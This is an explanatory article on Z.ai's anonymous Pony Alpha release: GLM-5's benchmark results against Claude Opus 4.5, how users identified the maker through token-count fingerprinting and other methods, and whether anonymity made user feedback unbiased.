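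### Forums and roleplay users

In Pony Alpha's first days, AI enthusiasts discussed other models more. AINews' *a quiet day* (2026), a digest for 6 to 9 February, drew on 544 Twitter accounts, 12 Reddit forums and 24 Discord servers. Its summaries of Twitter and Reddit focus on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. They cover the rumours about GLM-5, including a popular thread on the code found in vLLM, but do not mention Pony Alpha. Developers may well have been discussing the model in threads that the digest left out, but the omission fits poorly with the "global guessing game" described on *What is Pony Alpha?*.

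The GLM-5 thread was on LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. Its users had less reason than most to care about Pony Alpha, because they could use it only through someone else's machines. Some hoped GLM-5 would be no larger than GLM-4.5, so that it would stay affordable.

Published reports include almost nothing from roleplay users, although OpenRouter named roleplay as one of the model's four strengths. In roleplay, a person and a model write a story together, with the model speaking for one or more characters. Many enthusiasts do this through SillyTavern, a free program that can connect to OpenRouter, and compare models on its Reddit forum. AINews does not list that forum, and Ahmed tested only code.

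Roleplay users would have judged abilities that building a landing page or a game doesn't test. A roleplay model has to keep a character's voice, remember what happened many pages earlier and avoid repeating the same phrases. Failures in these areas may become obvious only after hours of use, and they produce no error message. Roleplay can also use a lot of tokens, because the program normally sends much of the story so far with every new message. Roleplay users may have contributed noticeably to Pony Alpha's traffic, but OpenRouter has not published a breakdown showing how much.

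## Whether measurements of GLM-5 bore out the praise

The most common verdict on Pony Alpha was that it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which had been Anthropic's best model until Opus 4.6 came out that week. After the launch, Z.ai and several outside testers published GLM-5's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. In these results, from February 2026, GLM-5 came close to Opus 4.5 on short, separate tasks but trailed it on larger jobs. The scores are for the released model, which may have differed slightly from Pony Alpha.

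### Scores close to those of Opus 4.5

SWE-bench Verified, then the most widely quoted coding benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model has to change a project's code so that automated tests pass. In its paper *GLM-5*, Z.ai reports that GLM-5 solved 77.8% of the problems, compared with 80.9% for Opus 4.5, a difference of about 15 problems. Z.ai wrote a prompt specifically for GLM-5, which may have raised its score slightly.

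The paper also has results for GLM-4.7, the model that GLM-5 replaced:

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-4.7 | GLM-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix problems in Python projects | 73.8% | 77.8% | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | The same in other programming languages | 66.7% | 73.3% | 77.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete jobs by typing commands | 41.0% | 56.2% | 59.3% |
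| CyberGym | Reproduce known security flaws | 23.5% | 43.2% | 50.6% |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 52.0% | 62.0% | 37.0% |
| MCP-Atlas | Use outside tools over several steps | 52.0% | 67.8% | 65.2% |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending business for a year | $2,377 | $4,432 | $4,967 |
| CC-Bench-V2, backend | Change server-side code | 19.6% | 25.8% | 26.9% |
| CC-Bench-V2, HTML | Build a complete web project | 35.4% | 38.9% | 52.2% |
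| CC-Bench-V2, chained tasks | Make a series of dependent changes | 43.0% | 52.3% | 61.6% |

GLM-5 and Opus 4.5 were closest on the backend tasks in CC-Bench-V2, Z.ai's own set of coding tests, where they differed by about one task out of 85. The tasks involve changes to real projects in six programming languages, and a task counts as solved only if the code passes every test written for it. Both models failed about three-quarters of the tasks, so a developer who correctly judged Pony Alpha to be as good as Opus 4.5 at this kind of work still had to check everything it wrote.

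GLM-5's biggest win, on BrowseComp, depends heavily on the software around the model. A long web search fills the context window with old pages, and Z.ai found that keeping only the results of the last five rounds raised GLM-5's score from 55.3% to 62.0%. Clearing old material more thoroughly raised it to 75.9%. Opus 4.5 also improved with such help, to 57.8%, but GLM-5 kept a large lead.

Two of Z.ai's other reported wins are weaker. It says GLM-5 beat Opus 4.5 on a version of Terminal-Bench with some ambiguous instructions corrected, but it gives Opus 4.5's score only for the uncorrected test. GLM-5 also scored 50.4% to Opus 4.5's 43.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, with tools allowed. But Z.ai tested GLM-5 only on the text questions, because the model cannot read images, while Opus 4.5's score covers the full set.

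GLM-5 also did well on LMArena, a voting arena outside Z.ai, where it came first among open-weight models for both text and code. Its text score of 1452 put it 11th overall, according to the Hugging Face article *GLM-5*.

GLM-5 scored 50 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which then combined ten benchmarks. GLM-4.7 had scored 42, and no open-weight model had reached 50 on that version of the index before. The firm's launch-day analysis, *GLM-5*, ranks the model third overall for agentic work, partly because of its results on a test of office tasks such as preparing presentations and analysing data. GLM-5 and Opus 4.5 were practically tied on that test. When Z.ai recorded the scores on 15 February, GLM-5 led by nine points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 51% of direct comparisons.

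Part of GLM-5's gain over GLM-4.7 came from declining to answer more often. On a test of factual knowledge, this cut its rate of invented answers by 56 percentage points, to the lowest of any model the firm had tested. That helps people who rely on the answers, but it doesn't mean that GLM-5 knew much more. GLM-5 also used about 110 million output tokens to complete the whole index, compared with 170 million for GLM-4.7. The Hong Kong computing service SCRP had complained that GLM-5 thought for longer than its predecessor, so the difference must depend on the task or the settings.

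### Finished parts and finished projects

CC-Bench-V2 also includes 220 web projects, each with a list of requirements. One sample task asks for a drawing tool with a brush, an eraser and a save button. If drawing and saving work but the eraser doesn't, the model gets credit for two requirements out of three but none for completing the project.

To grade the projects, Z.ai first checks that each one runs. A Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent then opens it in a browser, clicks through it and checks every requirement. Human experts agreed with the agent on 94% of a sample of 130 requirements, and most disagreements were over visual quality.

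Nearly all of GLM-5's projects ran, a slightly higher share than Opus 4.5's and a far higher one than GLM-4.7's. In plain HTML, GLM-5 met 76.3% of the requirements and Opus 4.5 met 82.2%. The gap was wider for complete projects: GLM-5 completed 44 of 113 (38.9%) and Opus 4.5 completed 59 (52.2%). Across all 220 projects, including those built with React and Vue, two popular toolkits for web pages, GLM-5 completed about 80 and Opus 4.5 about 105, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

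On the Vue projects, GLM-5 met more of the requirements than Opus 4.5, 77.1% against 74.3%, but completed only 16 of the 49 projects, while Opus 4.5 completed 23. The average Vue project had a little over four requirements, so a model that meets 77% of them, with its failures scattered at random, should complete about 33% of the projects. That is almost exactly GLM-5's rate. The same calculation gives 28% for Opus 4.5, but it completed 47%. Its failures must have been concentrated in fewer projects, while GLM-5 more often left one or two things wrong in a project that otherwise worked.

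On these tests, GLM-5's scores for individual requirements in HTML, React and Vue average 74.8%, while its scores for complete projects average 35.4%. The Hugging Face article mislabels the first figure as "74.8% end-to-end correctness", which would mean that three-quarters of GLM-5's projects worked completely.

GLM-5 showed a similar weakness on the chained tasks. Z.ai took series of related changes that programmers had made to real projects and asked each model to make them in order, building on its own earlier work. After each change, Z.ai ran the tests for that task and all the previous ones. GLM-5 passed 52.3% of the tasks and Opus 4.5 passed 61.6%. Z.ai attributes the gap to accumulated errors, since a poor edit in one task can break something several tasks later. GLM-5 was marginally ahead on a separate test of finding the right file in a large, unfamiliar project, so it doesn't seem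 to have had more trouble than Opus 4.5 navigating the code.

Z.ai designed these tests and had no commercial reason to make its own model look worse than Anthropic's, so the losses are fairly credible. The main doubt is that an Anthropic model marked the web projects and might have favoured Claude's way of building them. However, its marks agreed closely with those of the human experts, so a large bias is unlikely.

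People tend to miss this gap in short demonstrations because they judge them mainly by the parts that work. Ahmed's simulated desktop, whose dark-mode switch did not work, was impressive for one prompt but would have failed as a complete project. Someone looking at a screenshot has no list of requirements to check it against. Most demonstrations also stop at the first working version, before anyone has asked for the many further changes a real project would need.

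### A test with fresh problems

Another limitation of SWE-bench Verified is that its problems and solutions are public, so a model may have read some of the solutions during training. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automated way of collecting new problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, together with the software needed to run and test each one. The SWE-rebench public leaderboard uses recent problems, so a model is less likely to have seen the answers.

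In the January 2026 round, GLM-5 solved 42.1% of the problems and GLM-4.7 solved 41.3%. The published standard errors, which measure how much a score is likely to vary by chance, are 1.21 points for GLM-5 and 2.12 for GLM-4.7. To find the standard error of the difference, one squares both figures, adds them and takes the square root:

√(1.21² + 2.12²) ≈ 2.44 points

The difference between GLM-4.7 and GLM-5 is 0.8 points, about a third of its standard error. Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they treat it as real, so this test shows no clear gain for GLM-5. A true gain of five points would still fit the results, however, so the test doesn't prove that the models were equal either.

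The round had only 48 problems, AI-Radar reported. Five attempts at each make 240, and the scores correspond to 101 successes for GLM-5 and 99 for GLM-4.7. The leaderboard also gives the share of problems each model solved at least once in five attempts, which works out to 24 problems for GLM-5 and 27 for GLM-4.7. The standard errors seem to cover only the variation between repeated attempts, so a different set of 48 problems could have changed the scores by considerably more than those errors indicate.

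Opus 4.5 scored 43.8% in the same round, 1.7 points more than GLM-5, which is only slightly more than one standard error. The January results are therefore consistent with the verdict that GLM-5 was about as good as Opus 4.5 at fixing isolated problems. They are almost as consistent with the same verdict about GLM-4.7, which had attracted much less excitement. The newer Opus 4.6 was clearly ahead of all three at 52.9%.

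GLM-5 did better in the next round. It solved 62.8% of 57 new problems, close behind Opus 4.6 at 65.3%, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*. All the models scored higher, partly because the organisers had changed the rules. AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* reports that they replaced a limit of 80 steps per attempt with a cap on the amount of text a model could work with. The old limit may have held GLM-5 back more than Opus 4.6, or the new problems may have suited GLM-5 better. The gap between the two shrank from 11 points to 2.5, but with so few problems in each round, that is weak evidence for either explanation.

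GLM-5 improved on GLM-4.7 despite its SWE-rebench result. It scored 8 points higher on Artificial Analysis's index and 9 points higher on Z.ai's chained tasks, and its web projects ran far more reliably. The improvement seems to have been larger in agentic work and in building new programs than in fixing single faults in existing ones.

### Reviews after the launch

Reviewers mostly agreed that GLM-5 was the best open-weight model available, but disagreed about how close it came to the best closed models. *GLM-5 Scales Up*, a review from the education company DeepLearning.AI, found that it led open models on some coding and agentic tasks but generally trailed the leading proprietary models. The gap was small on Artificial Analysis's index, where GLM-5 scored 50, GPT-5.2 scored 51 and Opus 4.6 scored 53. Kimi K2.5, the previous open-weight leader, scored 47.

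The Hugging Face article calls GLM-5 a strong release but reports early users' complaint that its "situational awareness" lagged behind Claude's. The phrase here seems to mean noticing what else a job requires, such as changes to a related file. In AI safety research, it usually refers to a model's knowledge that it is an AI and perhaps that someone is testing it. The article sums up GLM-5 as good at carrying out instructions but perhaps less thoughtful to work with.

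This complaint is second-hand, and the article gives no names or examples, but it fits the measurements. A model that carries out each instruction well but takes too little account of the rest of the project would score much as GLM-5 did, well on single requirements and lower on complete projects and chained tasks.

The same article reports that informal trials gave mixed results and that many people questioned Z.ai's benchmark methods, though it doesn't say which numbers they doubted. It also says GLM-5 beat GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified, listing GPT-5.2's score as 75.4%, but Z.ai's paper lists 80.0% for GPT-5.2 at that model's highest reasoning setting. GLM-5's score falls between the two, and the lower figure probably comes from a different setting.

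Willison, an independent developer, ran a much smaller test on launch day, asking GLM-5 for an SVG drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, as he usually does with new models. He got "a very good pelican on a disappointing bicycle frame". The frame was a crooked red triangle. One drawing can't show much about a coding model, but this one fit the familiar pattern of a good overall result with one part wrong.

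### GLM-5 against the models of late 2026

By June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had become the leading open-weight model, scoring 51 on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index. Willison reported that it also placed second in LMArena's web development ranking, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

GLM-5 is now far behind the leaders. In October, Artificial Analysis's release page *GLM-5* gave it an estimated 28 on version 4.3.2 of the index. On version 4.3, published in September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 53. Among open-weight models, GLM-5.3 Flash, which Z.ai had tested anonymously as Ox Alpha, scored 42, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.

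GLM-5's score from Artificial Analysis fell from 50 in February to 28 in October because the firm had replaced several of the benchmarks with harder ones, not because the model got worse. Only scores from the same version of the test, or nearly the same one, are comparable. The firm has since moved to version 5. By August it had already marked GLM-5 as deprecated and was advising visitors to consider GLM-5.1 instead.

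## How users worked out who made Pony Alpha

On 8 February 2026, two days after Pony Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, davedean published strong evidence that it was a Z.ai model. The evidence came from fingerprinting, which means inferring a model or its family from measurable traits of its responses. davedean used the token counts that OpenRouter returns with each answer. Other users had weaker clues, including the codename, the timing and the name the model gave when asked what it was.

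### What a gateway can hide

When a program uses a model through a gateway, each response includes an ID and a record of the tokens used, and a failed request produces an error message. Companies format these details differently, so any of them can help identify the maker.

According to Roo Code, OpenRouter's team disguised the error messages and changed the message IDs before releasing Quasar Alpha, OpenAI's anonymous model of April 2025. OpenAI's IDs begin with "chatcmpl-", which many developers would have recognised, and its error for too many requests looks different from Anthropic's. A gateway like OpenRouter can change both without affecting the model's answers.

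The team expected experts to recognise two other traits, the tokenization and the format of tool calls. A tool call is a model's structured request for another program to do something, such as open a file or run a test. Coding agents depend on the exact format, so a gateway that altered it could break them. Agents also use token counts to estimate how much of the context window is left, and the counts determine the bill for a paid model.

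Users found these traits and others within days. Kilo Code's *Quasar Alpha* listed five signs that the model came from OpenAI. The model's tool calls had IDs in OpenAI's format, and it accepted a "name" field in messages, which only OpenAI and xAI supported. OpenRouter's details for each response also included an ID in OpenAI's style from the company running the model. The team had apparently changed the IDs in the messages but missed this one.

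These three signs come from the software that serves the model, and another company could copy them. Kilo Code acknowledged that someone might be imitating OpenAI's format. The signs also didn't show which OpenAI model Quasar was. Some people guessed a version of o4-mini, but it turned out to be GPT-4.1.

### The token test

For Pony Alpha, davedean started with a list of possible makers. OpenAI and Anthropic had just released new models, so neither was likely to have another one ready. People expected GLM-5 in February, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba's Qwen team had released a major model for a while. Companies tend to keep the same tokenizer for a long time, and those that publish their models usually publish the tokenizer too, so davedean could compare Pony Alpha's token counts with those of known tokenizers.

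The token count for a request includes any hidden instructions that the provider adds to the user's message, so davedean compared two requests. The first contains a short message such as "Hello", and the second contains the same message followed by a test string. The hidden text is the same in both, so subtracting the first count from the second gives the number of tokens in the string. In davedean's invented example, the counts are 2,014 and 2,018, so the added word takes four tokens.

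The next step is to run the same string through the public tokenizers. This works on an ordinary computer, because a tokenizer is a small program that runs without the model. Davedean used the tokenizers of GLM-4, Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.

The number 123456789012345 was a good test because models' tokenizers split it differently. Qwen 2.5's produces 15 tokens, one per digit. DeepSeek-V3's and Llama 3's produce five, as they would by grouping the digits in threes. Pony Alpha used nine, the same as GLM-4's tokenizer. That result is less regular, and another company would be unlikely to arrive at it by chance.

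Davedean tested 17 strings in all. These are seven of the more revealing ones:

| Test string | Pony Alpha | GLM-4 | Qwen 2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123456789012345 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| "Hello world" in Russian | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Short Chinese phrase | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Web address | 13 | 13 | 13 | 15 | 13 |
| Marker for the end of a text | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
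| Pair of control markers used by GLM models | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Llama, horse and unicorn emoji | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 |

Pony Alpha's counts matched GLM-4's on 16 of the 17 strings, Qwen 2.5's on 11, and DeepSeek-V3's and Llama 3's on 10 each. Six of the strings, including "Hello, world!", had the same count for every model, so they could not help tell the candidates apart. On the other 11, GLM-4 matched 10 times, Qwen 2.5 five times, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 four times each.

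The control markers are the best single piece of evidence. Developers use these markers to structure the text a model family processes, and the family's tokenizer treats each one as a single token. A tokenizer without those markers splits them like ordinary text. Pony Alpha used two tokens for GLM's pair, whereas the three unrelated tokenizers used six or eight. A company that had built its model independently would have had no reason to include GLM's markers.

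However, a company that had started from one of Z.ai's published models would probably have kept them. GLM's licence allows companies to build on its models, and the company Writer, for example, has named GLM-5.2 as the base of its model Palmyra x6 (Parikh, 2026, *Forty Questions*). The token test alone therefore couldn't rule out that Pony Alpha was another company's modified GLM.

Users could tell from the tokenizer that Z.ai had probably made Pony Alpha, but not which version of the company's model it was. They concluded that it was probably GLM-5 because Z.ai was about to release a model of that name.

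### The three emoji

The one string that didn't match GLM-4 consisted of llama, horse and unicorn emoji. Pony Alpha used seven tokens for it, two fewer than GLM-4. Davedean suggested that Z.ai had slightly updated the tokenizer, and argued that Pony Alpha was therefore more likely to be a new model than a version of GLM-4 with extra training. A company can't easily change the tokenizer of an existing model, because the model has learned what each token means.

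Z.ai's published details of GLM-5 support this explanation. A tokenizer has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary, and a larger one can represent more strings as single tokens. The paper *GLM-5* gives vocabulary sizes of 151,552 for GLM-4.5 and 154,880 for GLM-5, an increase of 3,328, or about 2%. A change that small would leave most strings' token counts unchanged and lower a few, which is the pattern davedean found.

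GLM-5's tokenizer uses entries that GLM-4.5's did not have. A copy of GLM-5's settings on Hugging Face lists its end-of-text token as number 154,820, which is higher than any number in GLM-4.5's vocabulary. The larger vocabulary size alone would not prove that Z.ai added tokens, because developers often pad the vocabulary with unused entries to reach a size that suits their hardware.

If GLM-4 splits each emoji into three tokens, giving one emoji its own token would reduce the total from nine to seven. That may be how the difference arose, but it is a guess. There seems to be no published count for the same emoji in GLM-5's tokenizer, although anyone could get one in a few seconds. The published figures make davedean's explanation likely but do not quite confirm it.

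The mismatch also does not establish that Pony Alpha was a new model, because Davedean compared it with GLM-4, not with GLM-4.7, the latest version at the time. If Z.ai had already changed the tokenizer by GLM-4.7, the emoji result would fit an improved GLM-4.7 as well as GLM-5.

### The model's own answers

Pony Alpha identified itself as GLM under certain prompts, according to the Hugging Face article *GLM-5*. The answer was correct, but such answers are poor evidence of who made a model, because a language model cannot look up which company runs it. It produces a name because that name appeared in its training text or in the prompt.

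Training text now contains many answers written by other models, so a model can learn to give a competitor's name. A user who suspects GLM and asks about it can also accidentally make that name more likely in the reply. The article doesn't give the prompts or the number of attempts, and users who got a different name may not have posted it.

The maker can also control how a model answers when users ask who made it. According to DEJAN's *Ox Alpha is GLM*, Z.ai's second anonymous model, Ox Alpha, had a hidden instruction to identify itself strictly as "ox-alpha" from an undisclosed organisation. DEJAN still got an answer identifying the model as GLM, made by Z.ai.

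The Hugging Face article also says that Pony Alpha's writing style matched the GLM series, but it doesn't describe a test. DEJAN tried to measure Ox Alpha's style by compressing texts. A compression program shortens a file by finding repeated patterns, so two texts with similar patterns compress better together than dissimilar ones. DEJAN compared 14 samples of Ox Alpha's writing with texts from five known models and took a vote among the closest matches for each sample.

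GLM-5.3 won for seven of the 14 samples and Claude Opus 5 for three. Random guessing among five models would give each about three wins, and would give any particular model seven or more only about 1% of the time. The method therefore did better than chance, but it was wrong for half the samples. GLM-5.3 was the only Chinese model among the five, so the test couldn't have distinguished a GLM model from a Qwen or DeepSeek model with a similar style.

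### Kilo's hint and the Year of the Horse

Kilo withheld the lab's name but told users that Pony Alpha was a specialised evolution of "one of the most beloved open-source models" from a "global lab", and that people who coded with AI every day might recognise it. One reader commented, "guess it is GLM 5".

If users trusted Kilo, the hint made Anthropic very unlikely, since the company keeps the weights of its Claude models private, but DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi were still possible along with GLM. The word "specialized" was misleading because it suggested an existing model adapted for a narrower purpose, whereas GLM-5 was a new and much larger general model.

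Pony Alpha also appeared when people expected GLM-5. According to the Hugging Face article, Z.ai had announced that it would release the model around the Spring Festival, the Chinese New Year holiday. The Year of the Horse began on 17 February 2026, so some users took "Pony" as a reference to it. Kilo instead presented the name as a joke about speed and reliability, with a pun on the Pony Express, the mail service of the American West.

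The name "Pony" and the release before the holiday both suggested a Chinese company, but other Chinese companies also had reasons to launch a model then, and users were waiting for DeepSeek V4. Without the token counts, users would have had at least two good candidates.

Z.ai is not known to have explained why it chose "Pony". The Next Web reports that it did explain Ox Alpha, which it named after a recent Chinese film whose title means "Ox Comes". The zodiac would not have helped users work out where that name came from.

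Many people still guessed wrong. According to a preliminary count in Z.ai's paper, 25% of users guessed Claude Sonnet 5, 20% guessed DeepSeek, 10% guessed Grok and "the rest", which would be 45%, guessed GLM-5. The 45% is probably a little high, because the count excludes guesses of Qwen, Gemini or any other model. Z.ai doesn't say how many guesses it counted or when people made them, and anyone who guessed on the first day couldn't have read davedean's post.

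### Ox Alpha in August 2026

Six months later, testers identified Ox Alpha faster and with more evidence. OpenRouter listed it on 20 August, and the independent researcher Ben Davis published a report the next day. 李's *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude，技术特征指向智谱未发布新模型* says Davis was 99% certain that the model belonged to Z.ai's GLM-5 series.

Davis repeated the token test with 25 prompts, and Ox Alpha's count was always exactly 75 tokens higher than GLM-5.3's. A constant difference is expected when two models share a tokenizer and one has extra hidden text. The 56-word instruction that DEJAN found probably accounts for the whole difference, since 56 English words come to roughly 75 tokens.

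Ox Alpha also accepted video, so Davis could run a test that was impossible with a text-only model such as Pony Alpha. Models turn video into tokens too, and companies do this in different ways. For example, some take more frames from a clip with a higher frame rate, and some use more tokens for a larger picture. Davis sent four controlled clips to Ox Alpha and to GLM-5V-Turbo, an earlier Z.ai model that handles images and video, and the two models' token counts were identical.

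Both models used about 147 tokens per second of video at any frame rate, and both adjusted the number of tokens to the resolution of each frame. Xiaomi's MiMo v2.5, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Z.ai's older GLM-4.6V behaved differently. This result could therefore narrow the search further than the text tokenizer, by separating recent GLM models from an earlier one.

Davis also had some weaker evidence. Ox Alpha rejected audio, as Z.ai's model did, while MiMo v2.5 accepted it. Ox Alpha used about 1.3 emoji per thousand characters, similar to GLM and Qwen models, while Claude, GPT-5.6 and Grok used almost none. Davis also mentioned Pony Alpha as a precedent, since Z.ai was now known to test models anonymously.

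On Monday 24 August the research firm CTGT published a separate analysis of Ox Alpha. According to The Next Web, the model's token counts for 11 strings, including Thai, Korean, Arabic and emoji, all matched those of the GLM-5 series. CTGT also looked at the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Ox Alpha accepted values only up to 1.0, which matched Z.ai's documented limit and ruled out Google, OpenAI and xAI.

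CTGT also recognised an error message. Z.ai's servers return an error about incorrect role information when a request labels its messages wrongly, and Ox Alpha returned the same error. Error messages were among the first things OpenRouter disguised for OpenAI in 2025, but this one evidently reached users unchanged. Two days after CTGT's report, Z.ai confirmed that the model was its own.

Davis named the right company but guessed that the model was more than twice its actual size. Ox Alpha and GLM-5V-Turbo produced text at speeds that differed by only 6%, so Davis guessed that Ox Alpha had a similar design, with 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. Ox Alpha turned out to be GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active, according to TechNode.

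Speed is a poor guide to size because it also depends on the processors, the software, the number of people using the service and the model's internal design. The new model's design was quite different. Raschka reports in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* that it combined several methods for reducing the computation on long texts and used a scaled-down version of GLM-5.2's mixture of experts. None of this affected the tokenizer, so token counts could match perfectly even for a model less than half the size Davis expected.

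Users could still misidentify a model's maker in 2026, as they had with Xiaomi's Hunter Alpha in March. The tests on Ox Alpha worked well because Z.ai hadn't changed its tokenizer or how it processed video, and people knew what to compare them with.

### How reliable is token counting?

Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested the method on 24 pairs of models, half of them from the same family. Chen sent 30 texts to both models in a pair, three times, and calculated the difference between their token counts for each text. The score is the share of texts with the most common difference:

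score = texts with the most common difference ÷ texts compared

Two models with the same tokenizer but different hidden instructions should score 1, because their token counts differ by the same amount on every prompt. Davis's 25 prompts for Ox Alpha would give that score. Davedean's 17 strings give 0.94 for Pony Alpha and GLM-4, and 0.65 for Pony Alpha and Qwen 2.5, the next closest model.

Chen used the first 12 pairs to choose a cut-off score of 0.725, which perfectly separated pairs of related models from pairs of unrelated ones. Davedean's results fall on the expected sides of that cut-off, but it may not transfer exactly because Chen used different texts.

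The method did less well on the other 12 pairs. Six produced too little data, mostly because of request limits or because the provider left out the token counts. Of the remaining six, the test correctly separated both pairs of unrelated models but matched only two of the four pairs from the same family. It missed a pair of Qwen 3.8 versions and a pair of DeepSeek V4 versions, whose counts differed by varying amounts.

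A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that two models have different makers. If Z.ai had replaced its tokenizer before Pony Alpha, davedean might have ruled out the right company. A match is stronger evidence, but Chen interprets it only as a sign that two models share a tokenizer and the surrounding format, not that one descends from the other. In Chen's first set, GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.2 scored a perfect 1 in every trial despite their different sizes and designs.

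Chen also points out that a dishonest gateway could rewrite the counts. This wouldn't affect anyone's bill for a free model, but it could confuse coding agents that rely on the counts.

### Identifying models from their answers

Other researchers have developed methods that need no token counts and instead rely on language models being bad at choosing at random. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, gave 165 models on OpenRouter simple requests in four languages, such as naming a random number between 1 and 100. The typical model gave its most common answer to each question about 71% of the time, and the most common answers differed between models.

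Bruckner repeated most questions 30 times and compared how often each model gave each answer. Assigning each model to the same family as the model whose answers were most similar was correct 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. Bruckner also tested whether the method could check a claim about a model's identity. When the cut-off was set to make the two error rates equal, the method wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of impostors.

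Parikh used 96 one-word questions, such as "Name a smell", and added up the evidence from each answer. One model might regularly reply "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, where most say "lavender". For each known model, the score of an answer is

log [(n + 0.1) ÷ (N + 0.1V)]

where n is the number of times that model gave the answer before, N is the number of times Parikh asked it the question, and V is the number of different answers from all models, plus one. The 0.1 prevents a single new answer from ruling a model out completely.

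Suppose Parikh had asked each model the question eight times and V was 20. A model that had said "petrichor" six times would score log 0.61, and one that had never said it would score log 0.01. One answer of "petrichor" would favour the first model by 61 to 1. Most answers are less distinctive, so the method adds the scores from many questions and chooses the model with the highest total.

Parikh picked the exact model out of 94 in 28.1% of cases with five answers, 54.5% with ten, 92.5% with 40 and 98.4% with all 96. A hidden instruction lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 points, and an invented persona lowered it more than a generic instruction to be helpful. Ox Alpha's instruction to call itself "ox-alpha" was a kind of persona, so it might have had a similar effect.

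A single long answer can also be enough to identify a model. In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models for 294 numbers between 1 and 355 in one reply. They trained a program on such lists to identify each model, using which numbers it preferred and how each number related to the ones before it. The program picked the right model out of 51 in 92.72% of cases from one list, and in 97.12% from four.

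These accuracy figures don't apply directly to a stealth release, because Parikh's tests, like those of Meng and colleagues, involved recognising models whose earlier answers the researchers already had. In early February, nobody outside Z.ai and its partners had answers labelled as GLM-5's, so either method would have had to pick a different model. At best it would have picked GLM-4.7, and users could have guessed the family from that.

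Bruckner's 59.5% is closer to the relevant figure, because that test compared each model only with other models. The figure may be too low for a large family with several recent versions, and too high for a company that has published little. Parikh also mentions FLIPS, a method that uses random sequences of two symbols generated by a model and can detect when the model is not among the known ones. It was right 90% of the time in a test that included unknown models, but detecting that a model is unknown doesn't reveal who made it.

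Bruckner also had to switch off reasoning so that the first word came straight from the model's habits, and left out models where this wasn't possible. Ox Alpha would not have qualified, because users could not switch off its reasoning. Davis and CTGT could still count its tokens, because reasoning lengthens the answer but does not change the number of tokens in the question.

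## Whether anonymity made the feedback unbiased

Z.ai argues in the "Easter Eggs" section of *GLM-5* that removing its brand let users judge the model on its abilities alone, which made their feedback "pure and unbiased". It adds that the anonymous release allowed it to "transcend geopolitical biases" and that developers embraced the model "because it worked".

The argument depends on four assumptions:

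1. Users did not know who had made the model.
2. Knowing would have changed their opinion of it.
3. Hiding the name did not distort their opinion in some other way.
4. The people who gave feedback were similar to those who would later use GLM-5.

If users would have judged the model the same way had they known Z.ai made it, anonymity neither harmed their feedback nor made it less biased.

### How many users knew

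The brand effect is the part of a user's judgement that comes from knowing, or believing, who made the model. About 45% of users guessed that Pony Alpha was GLM-5, according to the preliminary count in Z.ai's paper, and a correct guess can influence someone in much the same way as knowing.

Suppose users would rate the model 7 out of 10 if they had no idea who made it, and 6 if they knew it was Z.ai's. These ratings are invented. If 45% of users know, the average is

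0.55 × 7 + 0.45 × 6 = 6.55

A fully blind test would give 7 and a named one 6, so nearly half of the brand effect remains.

If the prejudice is against Chinese companies in general, the result is worse for Z.ai. DeepSeek, which is also Chinese, received 20% of the guesses, so about 65% named a Chinese lab. If all of those users took off a point, the average would be 6.35, and anonymity would have removed only about a third of the effect.

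Some users may also have rated the model too generously. If the 25% who guessed Claude each added half a point out of respect for Anthropic, the average in the first example would rise from 6.55 to about 6.68. That is closer to the blind rating of 7, but only because one bias partly cancels the other.

The 45% may not represent all users, because people who enjoy a puzzle are the most likely to post a guess. Many others may have used the model for work without caring who made it. If so, the test was blinder than the figure suggests.

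The share of people who suspected Z.ai probably also rose during the week. davedean's token test was public by 8 February. Two days later, Taibo argued that Kilo's hint about a popular open-source model pointed to either DeepSeek V4 or GLM-5, so Taibo's readers had reason to think the model was Chinese either way. Comments from the first weekend are therefore better evidence of unprejudiced opinion than comments from the following Tuesday.

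### Experiments with false labels

Researchers can measure a brand effect by giving people the same AI under different names. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) ran the experiment closest to Z.ai's concern, described in *The persuasive power of large language models*. They had 403 American adults debate government surveillance or social media with a chatbot. Some participants read that it was DiscoveryAI, from a new American company, and others that it was ZhengheAI, from a new Chinese one. All of them were talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue against whatever the person believed.

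On average, participants moved about ten points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, and the label made no reliable difference to how far they moved. Before the debate, those who expected a Chinese model rated its honesty and good intentions lower than those who expected an American one, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. Both groups thought the chatbot equally competent, and after the debate they did not differ reliably in how objective they found it.

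If developers react like these participants, seeing Z.ai's name would have reduced their goodwill somewhat but hardly lowered their opinion of its code. The comparison is imperfect because a debate isn't a programming task. Both companies in the experiment were also invented, so it measured reactions to a country and not to a company whose earlier models people might have tried.

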